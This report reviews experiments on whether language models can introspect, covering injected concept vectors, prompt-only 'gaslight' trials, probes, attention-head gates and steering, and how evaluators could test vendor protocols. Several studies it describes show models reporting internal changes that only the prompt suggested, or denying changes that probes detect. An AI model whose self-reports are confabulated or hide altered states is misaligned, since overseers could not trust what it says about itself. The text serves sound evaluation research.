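In these detection trials, something is odd exactly when a thought was injected, so a model could score well by noticing oddness of any kind. Singh and colleagues separated injection from oddness by adding a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". The prompt opens with about twenty sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Think about sushi constantly", and the experimenters add nothing to the hidden states.

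They could not run this on Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its hidden states, so they used open-weight models. With only the two original options, injection or no injection, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also called prompt-only trials injections. Singh and colleagues then offered a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Some of the results are below, as the share of trials on which the model claimed an injection:

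| Model and options | Nothing done | Vector injected | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, two options | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two options | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three options | 28.5% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, three options | 11.7% | 40.2% | 17.3% |

Gemma claimed an injection more than four times as often when it was prompted to obsess over a word as when a word was actually injected. With only two options, that answer is understandable, since the prompt had in a sense put a thought into the model. The third option removes this ambiguity, and when it was available, the smaller Llama chose almost at random.

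The larger Llama's result is more mixed. It reported an injection more often on real injection trials than on prompt-only trials, so its answers may carry some information about the source. But it attributed 37.6% of the real injections to the prompt, and on 55% of the prompt-only trials it answered that nothing had been done, even though the instructions to obsess were visible in the prompt. Its results also varied widely between concepts, and it performed near chance under a different wording. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' success in the original task could come from a general sensitivity to irregularity.

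They do not conclude that the models can't introspect. A real monitor might detect the content of a thought without identifying its source. Conversely, a model could learn to distinguish the two kinds of trial by some side effect of injection, without representing its own states.

This control applies to role-play protocols because every session with one is a prompt-only trial. Spezia's stack tells a model to look for an "inner echo", and the model then reports one. Since models can report an inner intervention when only text has influenced them, this report is no evidence that the model has observed anything beyond what the prompt suggested.

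### Labels that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for an experiment on introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning here that nobody could work out the right answer from the input alone. The second is second-order computation. Concept injection meets the first condition by design, since the text is the same with and without the injected vector. Other experiments can fail it even when they use hidden states.

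*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which people watch a readout of their own brain activity and learn to change it, for language models. The experiments use short first-person sentences about moral and immoral acts. For each sentence, the experimenters record the model's hidden states, measure how far they extend along a chosen direction, and convert the result to a label of 0 or 1. The model sees a series of labeled sentences and then predicts the label of a new one.

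Llama-3.1-8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best on the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse on directions with no clear meaning. Since the labels came from the model's own hidden states, Ji-An and colleagues took its success as evidence that it can monitor only a small part of those states.

A reader without access to the hidden states could also do well at this task. "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" describes something wrong, and after a few examples anyone would guess that wrong acts get one label and harmless acts the other. Singh and colleagues tested in two ways whether this explained Llama's accuracy. First, they shuffled the moral labels before computing the direction. The result was still a direction in the model's hidden states, but it no longer corresponded to morality, and Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by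 always guessing the more common label.

Second, for directions found without using moral labels, they trained a simple classifier on the model's word embeddings, the vectors for individual tokens before any layer has combined them. The classifier matched or beat the model's own predictions. They found the same problem in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, in which models had to report how strongly they held conflicting beliefs. A classifier given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models.

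The classifier's success shows only that the model could have used the input, and a model that fails to report one arbitrary direction may still have access to more useful states. But the task as Ji-An and colleagues ran it can't establish privileged access. A protocol's question about uncertainty has the same weakness. If a model reports doubt about long, smudged invoices and confidence about short, clean ones, the length and legibility of the invoices could explain every answer.

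The second condition is harder to test, since a first-order process and a second-order one can produce the same report. Singh and colleagues suggest what would strengthen the evidence from a feature that is active whenever a model says its processing has been disturbed. The feature should also respond to other kinds of disturbance, and other parts of the network should use it as information about the model's processing, such as to hedge an answer or redo a step. It should also follow the disturbance itself and not a side effect. For example, if injections usually make hidden states larger, researchers should test large states with no injection, and injections that leave the size unchanged.

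### How an injection becomes a report

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a process inside Gemma-3-27B, using 500 concepts. They broke the computation in each layer into features and found two groups that matter for detection. Features in the first group, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Those in the second group, called evidence carriers, are in the layers just after the injection. When a vector is injected, the evidence carriers respond to it and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

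Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the features. Resetting the top gates to their uninjected values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into runs with no injection made the model claim a detection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the features that most directly promote "Yes" had little effect. The injection therefore seems to work by suppressing a default "no", not just by promoting "yes".

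Naming the concept depends on largely different parts of the network than detecting it does. When the experimenters supplied the opening "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the model could often still name the concept with the gates reset. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) used a similar opening with two other models, so neither had to detect anything first. One named the injected word in 49 of 101 cases and the other in 93 of 99. A role-play prompt that asks a model to describe its inner echo also assumes detection, and the model can answer with whatever concept happens to be active.

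Training greatly affects how well models detect injections. Before its chat training, Gemma claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, the ability to tell whether there was an injection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, not after ordinary training on example answers.

Prompts also affect how well a model detects injections. Macar and colleagues report that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by including accurate information about introspection in the prompt. This is good evidence that a prompt can draw out a capacity the model otherwise hardly shows. But in Macar and colleagues' own tests, a more evocative description of injections, as strong associations "on the tip of your tongue", led the model to give more false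 alarms and detect fewer injections. The model also made up detections when asked to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. Spezia's stack, with its named character and its stories, looks more like the scene prompt than the factual one.

Models may be better at detecting injected concepts than they normally show. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states associated with refusing requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Separately, training a single vector that is always added to the network improved detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms.

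### Ten positions and two groups of attention heads

In yes-or-no tests, the vector may merely have shifted the model's preference for one word. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem with their ten-position task, which asks the model where the change was. The prompt labels ten words, for example from 0 to 9, and the model must answer with a label, or with "none" if it detects no injection. The researchers score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use text it has already generated, and no judge has to interpret the reply.

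| Model | Right position when injected | "None" when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. LLaMA's second figure is weak. The model reported a change on more than a third of the prompts that had none, and on 87% of them when the labels were digits in shuffled order. A user who saw only its reports of a change could not trust them much, although it named the right position far more often than chance.

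Zou and colleagues traced the answer to attention heads, the units within a layer that select which earlier tokens to draw on. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, again called gates, influences whether the model reports a position at all. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which position it reports.

To separate the roles of the gates and routers, the experimenters combined the gates' output from a run with an injection at one position (say, 3) with the routers' output from a run with an injection at another (say, 7). The models answered with the routers' position in about 38% to 40% of these trials, and with the gates' position in only 3% to 5%. When the experimenters set the gates to their uninjected values, the models mostly answered "none", even when the routers' output still contained the location.

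The conditions favoured the models. Zou and colleagues screened a large vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that each model located best, so a typical concept would give lower scores. In LLaMA and Gemma, they added the vector right after the first layer, at five or six times the size of the original hidden state. This nearly overwrites the network's representation of the word, which is a much cruder disturbance than slight uncertainty about an arithmetic answer.

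### Whether noticing an anomaly is introspection

Zou and colleagues do not accept that anomaly detection rules out introspection, as long as the report meets Lindsey's criteria. They take the gate experiment as evidence that the model does not translate the change directly into a report, since information about the location can be present in the network without reaching the answer.

The experimenters also argue that the models don't react to just any disturbance. With random vectors of the same size, the models found the right position at most 7% of the time, and reported changes about as rarely as they did with no injection. When one of the ten words in the text was replaced, with no injection, the models named that position only 1% to 11% of the time. Both results count against the simplest anomaly-detector explanation, but the first comparison is uneven because the experimenters had picked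 concept vectors that worked and did not screen the random vectors. Unscreened concept vectors would be a fairer match. Replacing one word is also a much weaker disturbance than twenty sentences about an obsession.

Both sides agree that some reports depend on hidden states when the text is held fixed. They disagree about whether a report such as "something changed at position 7" comes from a state about the model's own processing. Singh and colleagues compare the problem to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the bend a representation of temperature explains little unless something uses it as one. The gates and routers could be parts of a monitor in this sense, or ordinary detectors that happen to lead to a sentence about the model. It would help to test whether the same heads respond to naturally occurring faults, and whether the model then does anything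 about them.

It is unclear how often models' self-reports depend on their internal states. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered hidden states, attention heads and features in eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters, then asked each model whether its computation had changed. The area under the curve for telling real changes from sham trials was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

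The models' hidden states contained information about whether a run had been altered. A probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, recognised the altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model fine-tuned to report such changes did so almost perfectly. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but the confidence it gave separated real changes from sham ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.647, where 0.5 is chance.

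Ferrara's result contradicts the others less than it seems to, because Zou and colleagues chose the layer, strength and concepts that each model reported best, while Ferrara tested several kinds of change at several depths. Models may be able to report a few strong disturbances under favourable conditions but give no useful reports of most others. For an evaluator, the gap between the probe's results and the models' answers is the more important finding, because it means that a model's report that nothing has changed is poor evidence that its internal state is the same.

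### Decoding and steering a model's view of its own ability

Injected words like "bread" are very different from the states that matter for checking an invoice, such as confidence. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, looked for six states that are more relevant, including awareness of being evaluated, perceived risk and self-assessed capability. For each state, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in their framing. For self-assessed capability, one prompt describes the model as a mathematical expert with years of experience, and the other describes it as a small model that often makes mistakes. They then trained probes on the hidden states to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

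In the two largest Qwen models, the probes were right almost 100% of the time. They also worked on a new set of factual questions, averaging 81% accuracy across the Qwen models. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of general internal states of self-monitoring.

A simpler reading is that the probes detect the framing. The words "mathematical expert" appear in only one of the prompts, and in the 30-billion-parameter model the probe was already 90% accurate at the first layer. The new questions used the same framing templates, so a probe that recognised the templates would transfer just as well. To show that the state is an assessment, the researchers would have to leave out the framing and test whether the probe's output is higher on problems the model can solve than on problems of similar difficulty it can't.

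When Li and colleagues pushed the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden states along the capability direction, its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 25% to 44%. If that result holds up, a role-play prompt like "You are a mathematical expert" puts the model into a state that affects how well it works, not only how it talks. But the percentages match 4 and 7 right answers out of 16, the number of questions in another of their steering tests. If this test was also that small, the difference could easily be chance. Even if the effect is real, a state that the experimenter can raise by telling the model it is an expert is not by itself a check on the model's work.

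One of the six states shows that decoding a state isn't enough to establish that the model uses it. Probes distinguished almost perfectly between prompts asking for an explanation fit for a researcher and prompts asking for one fit for a five-year-old, but steering along that direction hardly changed the answers. The hidden states contained the information, but the later layers apparently made little use of that direction. An evaluator who hears that researchers have "found" confidence inside a model should therefore ask how the model's output changed when they altered it.

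A probe that predicts a model's weaknesses may not be detecting anything private to that model. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) applied the outside-observer test to probes, using models that take images as well as text. A probe on one model's hidden states predicted its accuracy under different image conditions, with a partial correlation of 0.44. Probes on two other models predicted that same model's accuracy almost as well, at 0.35 and 0.33. The 0.09 advantage could be chance, though the data were too limited to rule out a small real one. The probes seem mostly to have detected signs of difficulty that all three models share.

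### Where "Wait" comes from

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, traced the word "Wait" through the layers of two small reasoning models as they solved mathematics problems. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's hidden state to see which words that state makes most likely.

They describe three stages in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which has 28 layers. Around layers 8 to 15, the hidden states contain a direction that reflects how long to think, with "detailed" at one end and "concise" at the other. In layers 16 to 21, words that change the direction of an argument, such as "but", compete with words that conclude it, such as "so". In the remaining layers, "Wait" becomes increasingly likely until the model writes it.

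Du and colleagues then intervened at the start of this chain. Adding "Be detailed" to the prompt moved the hidden states towards longer thinking, favoured "but" over "so", and made "Wait" more likely. "Be concise" had the opposite effects, as did pushing the hidden states towards shorter thinking. The pattern also held for "Hmm" and for medical questions.

The paper compares the sequence to human metacognition, with monitoring in the early layers leading to regulation and then to visible reflection. The evidence is good for regulation but thin for monitoring. The first direction comes from comparing requests for detailed reasoning with requests for concise reasoning, so it reflects how much thinking the user wants. The paper does not test whether the signal is stronger after a wrong step than after a right one. Without that test, the result mainly explains how an instruction to be thorough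 leads the model to write "Wait". A role-play protocol could easily work in the same way, by making reflective words more likely throughout, whether or not the calculation is correct so far.

### Testing a protocol with open weights

These experiments don't show whether a given protocol helps a model report on its own states, but an evaluator with an open-weight model could test this by adapting the ten-position task. The evaluator first has the model total many invoices, then builds a doubt vector by taking the average hidden state just after wrong totals and subtracting the average just after correct totals on invoices of similar difficulty. Next, the model totals each of three other invoices in one conversation. The evaluator adds the doubt vector at one of the three totals without changing the text, then asks which total is least reliable, allowing "none" as an answer.

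The comparison needs trials with no vector, trials with a random vector of the same size, and prompt-only trials where a sentence casts doubt on one total. The evaluator runs each type of trial with a plain prompt, with the protocol and with a matched control. Before the comparison starts, the evaluator should set the concepts, layers and strengths using separate invoices.

Suppose that with the plain prompt, the model picks the altered total in 40% of trials with a vector and names some total in 6% of trials without one. With the protocol, it picks the altered total in 45% of trials with a vector and names some total in 60% of trials without one. The protocol has raised the number of correct reports, but a model that names a total at random 60% of the time would pick the right one 20% of the time. The model's doubts have become more frequent but less informative. If the figures with the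 protocol were instead 60% and 6%, the protocol would have made the model's reports more sensitive to an internal state, which is the effect its author claims. The evaluator could then check whether the model also adds up the doubtful invoice again.

A good result would meet the causal standard for that model and that kind of state, but not the second-order standard, for the reasons Singh and colleagues give. The doubt vector may also carry other information, such as how unusual the figures look, so the evaluator should repeat the test with vectors built from different sets of invoices.

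### What an API allows

Many companies use models only through an API, which accepts text and returns text. That rules out most of the methods above.

| Test | Open weights | API only |
|---|---|---|
| Injecting concepts or steering states | Yes | No |
| Training probes and tracing attention heads | Yes | No |
| Forcing a reply and asking whether the model meant it | Yes | Only if the provider allows edited replies, and without the injection |
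| Reading token probabilities | Yes | Only from some providers |
| Counting false alarms when nothing has changed | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt-only trials | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are still useful. An evaluator can tell a closed model that a researcher may have altered its hidden states, when nobody has, and count how often it reports a change. The evaluator can then add sentences that push a concept, or a protocol that talks about inner echoes, and measure how much the text alone increases those reports. If the protocol produces many more false reports, its transcripts are poor evidence of self-observation.

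An evaluator with only API access can't show that a model's self-reports depend on its internal states. The evaluator can change hidden states only by changing the text, so a report that seems to follow the model's state may be following the text. A lack of false alarms isn't enough evidence, because a model that always denies noticing anything would also have none. The evaluator also can't conclude that a closed model has no internal monitoring, since Ferrara's models held information that their answers left out.

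Results from other models are only a rough guide. Detection rates differed between Claude models, between stages of training and between prompts, and most of the open models in these studies are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Injection requires access to a model's internals, which Lindsey had for Claude because he works at Anthropic. If a vendor says that a protocol gives a closed model access to its own hidden states, the evaluator can ask whether the model's developer has run an injection test on that version of the model, comparing the protocol with a plain prompt.
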